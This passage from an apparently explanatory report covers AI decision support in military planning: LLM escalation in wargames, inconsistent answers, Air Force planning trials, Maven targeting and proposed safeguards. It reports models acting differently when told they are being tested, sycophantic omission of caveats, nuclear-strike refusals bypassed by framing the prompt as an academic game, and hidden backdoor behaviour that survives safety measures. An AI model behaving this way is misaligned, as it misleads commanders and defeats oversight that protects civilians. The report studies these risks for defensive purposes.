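Payne confirmed that newer models can still escalate as far as nuclear use when they play against each other. Jensen and colleagues found that models asked for a single recommendation almost never propose nuclear use but propose nuclear threats fairly readily. A commander is therefore more likely to receive bad advice to threaten nuclear use than to carry it out, and a threat may look like a cautious middle option. This finding revises the understanding from 2024 more than Payne's does.

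A model's answers to one kind of question also poorly predicted its answers to another. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers about crises, more than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69%. In the scenarios about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, each of the eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

Researchers have made less progress in comparing models with human experts. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and Payne's tournament had no human players. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with students in four political simulations. The claim that models are more aggressive than experts therefore still rests mainly on the 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, and it may not hold for current models.

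### Different answers to the same question

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two options can be about equally good. Disagreement is harder to excuse when one answer is a nuclear option and another isn't, which happened on 24% of escalation prompts overall and 42% for DeepSeek.

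Multiple-choice tests could exaggerate a model's inconsistency if the model gave the same analysis each time but chose a different letter. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) let models write freely and measured how similar their answers were in meaning. The models still gave inconsistent advice, sometimes recommending courses of action with almost nothing in common.

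An officer who asks a model once sees one confident answer and no sign that the next might contradict it, whereas a commander usually knows when human advisers disagree. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks three times has about an even chance of never seeing that recommendation (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and one who asks ten times has an 11% chance.

A model can give consistent advice that is still bad. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. By contrast, 78% of DeepSeek's recommendations for nuclear use came from prompts to which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so repeating the prompt would often have shown that those recommendations were unstable.

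### Small changes in wording

Setting the software to always select the most likely next word removes most of the randomness. Shrivastava and colleagues tried this and then rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the rephrasing could change the advice more than randomness did. A headquarters therefore can't make the advice consistent just by changing this setting.

Some changes in a prompt should affect the advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the study had no neutral standard for telling them apart. Sentences stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had smaller effects, significantly increasing nuclear recommendations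 for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that language can matter much more. Nine models advised an invented country that had nuclear weapons against one that had none. According to the prompt, leaders expected to win, a nuclear strike would bring immediate victory, and the enemy couldn't retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was already certain to win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose to launch in 40% of 30 runs in English, but in none in Japanese.

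Touchent then told the model to write out all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese and the rest of the prompt stayed in English, the rate was 37%. The rise to 93% is more worrying for a military staff, because asking software to write out its reasoning sounds like a precaution. Japanese did not have the same effect on every model, and five, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs whatever the language.

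Models also respond differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost as either low or high. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a decrease in all 20 models.

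The extra sentence also changed what the answers depended on. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties mattered most for 12 with it. This shift happened mainly because success and domestic support lost influence, as the weight on civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall. The sentence was unusually blunt, and Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But an official who tests a model openly and likes the result could get different advice from it in use.

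### Agreement with the officer's stated view

A commander's opinion may also influence a model's answer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to adapt its output to please the user, even when the result is wrong. It traces the idea to research on training models with human ratings, which can reward approval more than accuracy.

Open agreement is the easiest form of sycophancy to notice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also lists leaving out uncomfortable caveats, matching the user's certainty, and abandoning a sound position because the user objected without new evidence. Suppose a general writes that a bridge crossing tonight is clearly the best plan and asks for the details. A sycophantic model might produce a competent timetable and omit the report of mines on the far bank. Nothing in the timetable would be false, so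 checking each statement wouldn't reveal the omission.

The evidence on sycophancy comes mostly from civilian use. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for the user's side than against it, but even chatbots made more sycophantic for the study did not polarise people's choices. Flattering advice may therefore do less harm than its tone suggests, at least when people have other reasons for their decision. A commander who has only the model's summary of the intelligence has fewer such reasons.

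*SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and even more so when users wrote in the first person. It also cites a benchmark in which rebuttals with citations were the most effective at getting models to change their answers. Officers often argue by quoting doctrine, so a model might change its answer in response to an irrelevant paragraph from a manual.

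### Whether a game is evidence about a staff tool

The results of these games may reflect the prompts and scoring more than the advice a headquarters would receive. A model playing a president has an opponent, a way to win, and moves that take effect, whereas a staff tool answers an officer who can ignore it. The designers also chose rules that make violence likely. Payne's game rewarded the more forceful side, Touchent's guaranteed a win for launching, and strikes made up half the options in Drinkall's. Models are also trained on a great deal of writing about games, and they may be playing to win.

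Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of Payne's games, while the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. The studies used different models, scenarios and scoring, but the gap is so large that it would be unwise to treat either number as a forecast of what a model would do in a real crisis.

However, the role of adviser doesn't explain the gap. Touchent's models were also advisers, and most launched readily when they were instructed to win and the prompt removed the risk of retaliation. An officer's prompt also contains goals and leaves things out. If the officer asks only how to defeat the enemy brigade, the model may give little weight to anything else.

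Some staff tools will also run wargames. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project to draft operation plans and test courses of action in automated wargames with AI agents. The behaviour of an agent playing a head of state would directly affect the advice planners receive. If such agents never make concessions, as in Payne's tournament, planners could conclude that diplomatic pressure is useless against a real government.

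The objection least affects comparisons within a study, because every model faced the same rules. LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 had the same menu of actions, but one struck civilian targets in four times as many runs as the other. Chupilkin's models received the same facts with and without the extra sentence. A model that gives contradictory answers to one prompt is unreliable on that question however a researcher scores the answers. None of these results show how an officer would use a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues call for tests of complete systems, with their own instructions and documents, and for studies of people working with them.

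### Safeguards, tested and untested

**Benchmarking before use.** Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal risk, and his results support this. Replacing LLaMA-3.1 with Gemini-2.5 would have reduced the share of runs with a civilian strike from 67% to 17%. He did not test whether people make better decisions with the model that scores better. Thirty runs are also too few to show that a model rarely chooses civilian targets. Chupilkin recommends comparing tests whose purpose is stated with tests whose purpose is less obvious. Payne's results suggest testing with and without a deadline. A force would also need to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

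Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat each question and shuffle the answer options. Repetition showed disagreement among the answers that a single query would have missed, but they did not test whether it helps officers. It could backfire if an officer keeps asking until he gets an answer that supports the plan he already prefers. To prevent this, staff would have to fix the number of queries beforehand and show the commander every answer. Some of the queries should also use different wording, because rephrasing can change the answers more than randomness does.

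One safeguard is to ask models for de-escalatory options. Making such options available was not enough in Payne's tournament, where models chose none of the eight concessions on offer. Jensen and colleagues had somewhat better results when they reran a small sample of prompts and let models reject the listed options and propose their own. On arms control, models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Across all topics, 12 of the proposed alternatives differed from the model's usual answer, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

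*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two simple interventions meant to reduce escalation in a 14-day wargame. They required little expertise and gave "promising initial results". The experiment used one smaller model without safety training, chosen because it was likely to escalate often, so the benefit may not carry over to the models that armed forces buy.

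Chupilkin's extra sentence had a large effect on current models, but it would make a poor safeguard. It lowered scores partly because models gave less weight to the war's chance of success, which a leader needs to know. A better instruction might require the model to include at least one option that avoids force, with that option's drawbacks and chance of success, but none of these experiments tested this.

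The findings that *SWAY* cites suggest an easy precaution against sycophancy. A commander could ask which crossing is best and why each might fail, without first naming a favourite. The evidence that phrasing affects a model's answers comes from controlled experiments, but not from military ones.

One possible safeguard is to bar staff from asking language models some strategic questions. Jensen and colleagues oppose using language models to make nuclear decisions. Nuclear-armed states' promises to keep those decisions human would not stop an official from asking a model whether to issue a nuclear threat. Refusals built into the models offer little protection. Models almost never refused to answer Jensen's scenarios. Touchent found that several models declined to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine answered once the prompt described the same decision as a move in an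 academic game. A ban would therefore have to restrict what staff may ask, keep records of their prompts, and cover questions presented as exercises. None of these studies tested such a rule. It would also need an exception for people who run real exercises, and the results of those exercises could still reach a leader during a crisis.

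## Technical safeguards in engineering tests and military exercises

The models in the simulated crises advised invented governments, and no staff officer had to act on their answers. Armed forces have also tried planning and targeting software with serving personnel. These trials mostly measured how quickly people and machines produced plans and how many of the plans would work. They tested few of the features that researchers and engineers have proposed, which might catch a bad plan or a wrongly nominated target.

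### The Air Force's planning sprints

Air battle managers direct aircraft, match weapons to targets and rearrange missions when something changes. Since mid-2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which developers write software to help these managers. In 2026 a larger trial, MASH, combined tools from the first three sprints. Nearly all the published figures on DASH and MASH come from Air Force officials.

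| Trial | Software's task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, mid-2025 | Propose actions, such as a strike or refuelling | About seven times faster with software | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, mid-2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | On par with people; 70% valid in one case |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write plans that combine air, space, cyber and other forces | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
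| MASH, May 2026 | All of these in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by a captain's account | No figure published |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian personnel worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The first scenario gave them practice, which may explain part of the gain in speed. Having half of them use the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

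The speed reported for DASH 2 covers only writing plans, not checking them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster than people. But Major General Robert Claude said that some of its plans wouldn't work and the errors were subtle. His example, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. If an officer needs one minute to check each of ten plans, the software's advantage shrinks from 400 times to about five, assuming that people check their own plans as they write them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than anyone could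 have checked in that time.

The most striking result came from DASH 3, in which American, British and Canadian personnel took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports scores of 97% and 48%. The 97% is for the best tool, and the Air Force hasn't published scores for the others. The Air Force scored the plans itself, and the published accounts omit how many plans it scored and whether the scorers knew which ones came from software.

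Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, listed several more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training, gave them about 20 pages to read beforehand and put them under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative documents so its software could use them. Ohlund also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan.

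Because of these caveats, the gap between 97% and 48% is a poor estimate of the difference in an ordinary headquarters. The result still has some value, because wartime staffs also face unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and people in the trial forgot or misremembered details that the software retained.

The 2026 trials have produced less evidence about quality. In MASH, personnel evaluated the tools with the developers sitting directly behind them (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is a good way to improve software, but the evaluations are weak evidence of its quality because the evaluators had helped to shape the tools. The Air Force announced the results of its latest DASH on 8 September (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). This time it compared runs with and without the companies' software and measured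 the process in real time, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for the quality of the plans.

### Targeting exercises with Maven

The US Army's main series of targeting exercises, Scarlet Dragon, began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the XVIII Airborne Corps' headquarters. General John Cogbill said at a conference that the original aim was for AI to find possible targets in surveillance data and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024). The corps and a group of technology companies developed the Maven Smart System through these exercises, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*.

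Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports at least ten rounds of the exercise and a possible rate of 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the 20-person cell that reportedly matched a staff of more than 2,000 could spend 72 seconds of combined work on each target. The U.S. Department of War says a later round tested whether a rocket-artillery unit could receive targeting data through Maven while it loaded a launcher onto a transport aircraft and deployed. These are tests of speed and communications, and the Army hasn't published how many of the targets in its exercises were wrong or how many of those errors the staff caught.

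The Air Force also tested Maven in December 2024, looking for improvements in the speed, scale and accuracy of dynamic targeting. Henley's *ShOC-N Capstone, Human-Machine Teaming experimentation to optimize the kill chain* quotes the lead planner as expecting the data to show that automation helps, but includes no results. A trial in June 2025 was better designed because personnel made their own plans without relying on the AI, and observers compared these with the AI's. The differences would be very informative if the Air Force published how often they occurred and who was right, but *Air Force Battle Lab advances the kill chain with AI, C2 Innovation* (Henley, 2025) mentions only that they showed the strengths of human judgement.

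### Why a good score can hide a disaster

A score such as 97% gives every unworkable plan the same weight. Suppose one tool writes 100 plans, three of which leave an aircraft short of fuel in a way that any pilot would notice. Another tool writes 100 plans, one of which has the same kind of mistake and one of which includes a strike on an occupied shelter. The second tool is far more dangerous, even though it scores 98%.

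Six thousand solutions to 20 problems also amount to little more than 20 independent trials, because a flaw in how the software handles one problem may appear in all 300 solutions to that problem. Even if none of the 20 problems led to a disaster, the software could still cause one on one problem in seven.

An exercise may not include rare events. The DASH 3 simulation couldn't fully model weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. This made it a weak test of whether the software would repeat the mistake with infrared weapons and cloud. Ohlund reported no hallucinations (invented facts), but the organisers had supplied an agreed set of data. An exercise with clean data can't test how a tool would treat a ten-year-old record of a school unless someone deliberately adds one.

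Faster planning can also make a rare flaw cause harm more often. A staff that takes 19 minutes per plan writes about 25 plans in an eight-hour day, and one that takes a minute per plan writes 480. If one plan in 1,000 contains a disastrous flaw that reviewers miss, and the staff carries out every plan, a disaster occurs about every 40 days at the slower rate and every two days at the faster one. The faster staff avoids this increase if it uses the extra plans to choose a better one instead of attacking more often.

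Test results are even harder to apply to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and choose their own sources and tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that are less reliable for agents. One is that the system in service is the same one that passed the test, but an agent that remembers earlier work changes from week to week without an announced update.

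Richard and colleagues think that, as test methods mature, armed forces could use testing to support narrower claims than "the system is reliable". Examples are that an agent works within a stated set of missions, obeys certain limits while running, and varies by a known amount from one run to the next. These claims are specific enough for a tester to disprove if they are false. Richard and colleagues also propose giving test results an expiry date.

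### Confidence that matches accuracy

Software is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 85 of every 100 labels shown with 85% confidence are correct. Calibration addresses overconfidence, as in the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence but was right a quarter of the time. Developers calibrate a system by comparing its confidence scores with known answers and adjusting scores that are too high or too low.

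Calibration can hold on average and still fail where it matters. In this invented example, every label carries a score of 85%:

| | Labels | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Villages | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 100 | 85 | 85% |

The developer could truthfully call the system calibrated even though most of its labels in villages are wrong. Developers can fix this by calibrating separately for each setting, if they have enough checked examples from villages. They also need new examples whenever conditions change, but few sites in a war have confirmed labels.

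*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes "confidence gates", which use the confidence score to decide what happens to an output next. The paper presents a conceptual design and reports no experiment. A gate might send every label below 80% to a senior analyst. In the example above, all 11 wrong village labels would pass this gate without going to the senior analyst.

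A reliable confidence score can also get lost when a language model turns it into prose. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, packets of ten to twelve invented planning documents and asked for a mission analysis, the stage where a staff defines its problem before proposing solutions. Experts had listed mistakes to watch for, such as presenting a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact. The models made more than a quarter of the listed mistakes, about four per brief. A simple precaution would be to have ordinary software copy the original score next to the sentence that relies on it, so that the model's wording can't replace it.

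### Flags for old data and unfamiliar conditions

A data-age flag warns the user when a record is older than a set limit. A provenance display shows where the record came from and which other records repeat it. Both address failures like the one at Minab, where officers reportedly worked from an outdated classification.

A flag for outdated target records has to use the date someone last observed the site. If it uses the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake makes a ten-year-old record look new. The age limit that triggers the flag should also depend on the kind of target and on who might be harmed, because a single limit could produce so many identical warnings that staff treat them as routine. Ranking the warnings by the estimated number of people inside would make the important ones easier to see, although that estimate may itself be old.

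Dates and sources can disappear when data move between systems. Cropsey, the Air Force's battle-network official, named incompatible data formats as one of his toughest problems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In MASH, the Air Force Research Laboratory supplied an "orchestrator", software that lets different companies' tools exchange data and the descriptions attached to them. Tracking provenance requires this kind of software. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone checked that records kept their dates when they moved between tools.

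Software can also warn that conditions differ from its training data. An image classifier might measure how closely a new image resembles its training images, and withhold its label if the resemblance is too weak. This works best for visible differences, such as snow, a new camera angle or an unknown type of vehicle. It would probably miss a barracks that has become a school, because the training data contain plenty of ordinary buildings. A decoy that looks exactly like a tank would also trigger no warning. The absence of a warning therefore isn't evidence that a label is right, and the display should make this clear to the user.

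### Several options instead of one answer

A decision-support system can show users several plans to compare, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Van Diggelen, the TNO researcher on the panel that Woodcock recorded, argued that this encourages a more critical attitude than presenting only the highest-scoring option, and can help people overcome the system's mistakes. He also warned that users may not have time to consider everything in a detailed explanation.

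Giving a commander several options fails as a safeguard if the options differ only in detail. For example, three plans for bombing a farmhouse all assume that it is a command post. War on the Rocks calls a related problem the "triage trap", in which software quietly determines which options a commander sees. Designers could counter this by requiring the software to offer at least one option that would still make sense if the main assumption were false, such as watching the building for another day. The software should also show at least the analyst which options it discarded and why.

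*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can support decisions during a ground battle, and in some cases finish its whole analysis in time. In other cases, it may be better to show results one by one as the computer produces them, using an "anytime" algorithm, which can return its best answer so far whenever the user stops it. An officer who stops the search early chooses only among the options found so far. It is still an open question how to group the results so that people can take them in. The DASH trials counted the options the software produced, but the published results don't show whether having more options led commanders to choose better.

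### Cross-checks and an AI critic

The best cross-check uses evidence the first system didn't have, since a check that repeats the same errors adds nothing. Some of these checks are simple. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, published by the US Army War College, describes a planning tool called Donovan that guessed at movement times instead of calculating them and could not reason about geography. A conventional route calculator would catch many of those errors. A fixed rule could likewise reject any infrared-guided weapon when the forecast shows thick cloud. In one DASH 2 case, officials estimated that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

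Fixed rules catch only mistakes that someone has foreseen. War on the Rocks proposes adding an AI critic that would argue against each target recommendation. In the farmhouse case, it might object that a field hospital would leave the same traces and that the villagers' posts were a week old. Staff would need time to answer these objections, and they will learn to ignore a critic that objects to everything.

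No published exercise has tested such a critic on real staffs, but *MA-Bench* gives some evidence about what it would have to do. The best model met 62% of the experts' requirements, and about 60% of all failures were omissions. Models did worst at identifying what information the commander still needed, which they got right 31% of the time. A critic that only looks for false statements would miss the omissions, and therefore most of the failures.

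The benchmark also used a language model as the marker. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the marker scored 0.54 against the majority view of four military planners, who averaged 0.43 with one another. This is encouraging for AI checkers, but the marker worked from a list that human experts had written for each scenario, so it did not have to discover what was missing. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also had no briefs written by human staffs for comparison. Most of them work for Scale AI, which sells planning software.

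The result supports a narrower design than an open-ended critic. Experts would write a fixed set of questions in advance, such as when someone last saw the site, what else could explain the evidence and who sleeps next door. Software would check whether each target nomination answered them. The check would show which questions were unanswered, but not whether the answers were true.

### Deception and corrupted data

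An enemy can feed false information to sensors during an operation or corrupt a model's training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that a model may have hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and they cite research in which such behaviour survived safety measures, including deliberate attempts to expose it. Passing a test therefore can't prove that nobody has tampered with the model.

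The proposed defences work in layers. Developers can control who may add training data and keep a record of every change. Testers who didn't build the system can try to mislead it. In operation, the software can compare readings from sensors that an enemy would find hard to fool in the same way, and return to an earlier version if the current one behaves strangely. Each layer has a drawback. For example, if the software rejects every report that disagrees with the others, it would also reject the report from the one patrol that has noticed families moving into a building.

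Keeping parts of a system separate limits the damage when these defences fail. Ryan Tseng of Shield AI, an American defence company, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an aircraft's flight controls should be in a different part of the system from language models and other complex software. Similarly, a headquarters could let a language model read its target database but not edit it. The published accounts of DASH and Scarlet Dragon give no results from tests with corrupted data, perhaps because armed forces would keep such results secret.

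### Logs for later audit

A log lets investigators reconstruct a decision, which Central Command couldn't do when asked whether Maven had contributed to the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Wei and Shu propose recording the model and its version, the prompts, the rules that applied, any human intervention and the outcome. The log should also include how long the user spent on the output and the exact output itself, because a language model may answer differently if investigators repeat the prompt.

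Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want to preserve reasoning traces, the text in which some models work through a problem before answering. These may help an investigator see which report the model relied on. But a trace is also generated text and may leave out what influenced the answer, so they ask for traces that are faithful as well as readable. If a supplier hides part of the processing, the military's log will not include that part, even if it records everything the military can access.

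Logging can't stop a strike, but it can prevent later ones if someone reads the records, finds a problem, such as analysts approving village labels in ten seconds, and has the authority to fix it. Automatic recording is practical: the Air Force's latest DASH experiment recorded how crews worked and showed the measurements to users and developers while it was still running. Because a fast, smooth process can still put a school on the target list, an audit needs more than these measurements.

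### Separating output from force, and replacing the model

Wei and Shu want the software to provide only information, with no way to trigger an attack. A separate system, under military control, would accept an order only from an authorised person. This separation guards against a model that malfunctions or misreads an instruction. It does little to stop a person from approving everything, and staff may weaken it later by adding a convenient link between the two systems. When the Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, an order to ready the launchers was enough to fire them because they were in automatic mode. Testers would therefore have to confirm that the separation holds in every mode, including those meant for emergencies.

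Replaceable models address the risk that a supplier will withdraw its model, change it or restrict its use. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance showed that risk. Models can also stop working on particular subjects. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one of the ten scenarios and four of five for another. A headquarters that depended on that model would need a substitute or a manual procedure ready.

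The ability to replace one company's tool with another's is the safeguard with the best support from trials. In both 2026 experiments, competing companies' tools ran through the government's orchestrator, and in MASH users saw the same screens whichever tool was running. The trials showed that tools can be exchanged, but they did not show that exchanging them is safe. An officer who has learned that one tool misjudges cloud cover may not notice that it has been replaced by another with different weaknesses. The display should name the model and version, and a replacement should pass the same tests as the original.

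One objection to making models replaceable is that a supplier's restrictions, which Wei and Shu treat as a loss of state control, can also restrain a government. If models are easy to exchange, an armed force can choose the one that refuses the fewest requests. Replaceability protects the chain of command from its suppliers, but other people have to rely on the law and the force's own rules for protection.

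### Seconds or hours

| Safeguard | Published evidence from trials | Time at which it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | Measurable, but no figures from these exercises | Seconds, if developers calibrate beforehand |
| Data-age and provenance flags | Palantir added related tools to Maven after Minab; no error rates | Seconds for a flag, hours to find newer evidence |
| Warnings of unfamiliar conditions | Proposed only | Seconds |
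| Several options | Exercises counted options, not their effect on choices | Minutes to hours |
| Fixed rules | One estimated improvement in DASH 2 | Seconds |
| AI critic | Proposed; one related benchmark | Hours |
| Defences against corrupted data | Proposed; no published results | Mostly before use |
| Audit logs | Exercises recorded how crews worked; no published test of an audit | Recording at any speed, review afterwards |
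| Output that cannot trigger force | Proposed only | At any speed |
| Replaceable models | Exchange of tools tested, effect on errors not | Before an operation |

A crew with a minute to respond to a missile doesn't have time to read a provenance record or consider a critic's objections. Its safeguards must be automatic and tested in advance, and each warning needs an agreed response. If the software flags an approaching object as unlike anything in its training data, the crew must already know whether to hold fire. The right response may differ between a night of heavy missile attack and a week in which nearly every aircraft overhead is friendly. An air-defence system that must sometimes fire automatically also can't keep its output fully separate from the use of force, so it depends more on narrow limits on where and when automatic firing is allowed.

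Campaign planners have time for the slower safeguards. Within a 72-hour cycle, an analyst can request a new image, compare options that rest on different assumptions and answer a critic's objections. But a planned strike can suddenly become urgent, as it did at the farmhouse, leaving too little time for these steps. Software could then show any unanswered objections to whoever makes the new decision. The commander choosing the larger bomb would see, beside the estimate of five deaths, that nobody had yet ruled out a field hospital.

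## Procedural safeguards in official rules and audits

Procedural safeguards are rules that require someone to answer an objection before a commander approves a strike. Without such a rule, the commander can approve the strike even when software shows that nobody has ruled out a field hospital.

### Proposed procedures and who would carry them out

CSET's framework for commanders at the operational level contains the most detailed proposals. It assigns only some tasks to a particular level of command, so the last column below is partly a judgment about where each would fit best. The last two procedures extend rules that armed forces already have for attacks of any kind.

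| Procedure | Origin | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on when, where and for what staff may use a system | CSET | Operational commander |
| Regular recertification of units | CSET | Tactical units and operational staffs, with a higher headquarters as examiner |
| A responsible-AI officer who records incidents | CSET | One officer in each unit, reporting to a higher authority |
| A named person who answers for each engagement | Existing command responsibility | Whoever approves the strike |
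| Referral of ambiguous cases | Existing approval rules, such as casualty cut-offs | The next level of command |

Limits on place and purpose are useful because the same software can be reliable in one setting and poor in another. The classifier in the earlier example was right far more often near a front line than where military targets were rare. A corps commander could let staff use it to nominate targets near the front but only to count vehicles in a city. The adjustable settings that CSET recommends can also weaken protection. Commanders in Gaza, for example, reportedly chose the rating above which Lavender classified a man as a militant. One remedy would be to let any commander tighten a setting but require a superior's approval to loosen it.

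Recertification can fall behind software updates. If a unit recertifies once a year and the supplier changes the model every month, the unit spends eleven months using versions it has never passed a test on. It is therefore more useful to recertify after events such as a new model, a move to another theatre or the loss of several experienced analysts than on fixed dates. CSET suggests that units share performance figures with data scientists and testers, which could reveal a decline between certifications.

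CSET compares responsible-AI officers to the people who run existing military safety programmes. They would teach colleagues about the software, pass on new information and report incidents upwards. Their records would include users' mistakes as well as flaws in the system. If they recorded only system flaws, a case such as Minab might be left out, because Palantir maintains that its software did not fail. One weakness is that these officers may have to report errors by the commander who writes their evaluations. American civil aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which neither licenses nor punishes them.

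Naming one person responsible for each engagement is meant to stop everyone from relying on somebody else's check. If that person sees only the final order, the procedure achieves little and may only determine in advance who takes the blame. At the farmhouse, the commander would have signed for a label that an analyst approved two days earlier. A better record would name the person behind each judgement, including who confirmed the building's use and from what evidence.

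A rule that sends doubtful cases to a more senior officer needs a definition of doubt that doesn't depend only on the software's confidence score, since a ten-year-old record can have a high score. Referrals can also overload senior officers. If a staff assesses 1,000 targets before a campaign and refers a fifth of them, a general who spends ten minutes on each referral needs more than 33 hours. A general who looks at the same screen as the analyst has no new evidence, so the case should go to someone who can order a new image or send a patrol.

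### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. The updated version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

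The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The weapon's software may find, point out and rank possible targets, as long as the operator makes the choice. The directive therefore covers some decision-support functions when they are part of a weapon, but not a separate program that does the same work in a headquarters and passes the result to the crew of an ordinary aircraft. Maven, for example, can help rank a thousand targets without the senior review that a new drone would need if it selected its own targets.

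NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* identifies a wider gap in the directive, which has no specific rules for using and testing AI. A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning, and much military AI is used outside weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right when it merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would close much of the gap, but it would be awkward to apply to a platform that nominates targets and also tracks trucks and drafts briefings. A senior review of every update could also take longer than the interval between updates. Reviewers could reduce that difficulty by examining only particular functions, such as target nomination and collateral damage estimates.

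### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack, deals with decision support more directly. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also raises the possibility that fast-moving wars will require fully autonomous systems. The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise anyone to change how strikes work today, but it may well influence what planners ask suppliers to build.

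The same document warns forces to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and says automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, timing and compliance with the law of war whatever tool they use. The document also acknowledges that AI-assisted decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Officers would need more specific orders to know how old a target record may be or whether a second source is compulsory.

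According to one passage, AI will confirm information by comparing target data from several platforms. This comparison would help only if the platforms had observed the site separately.

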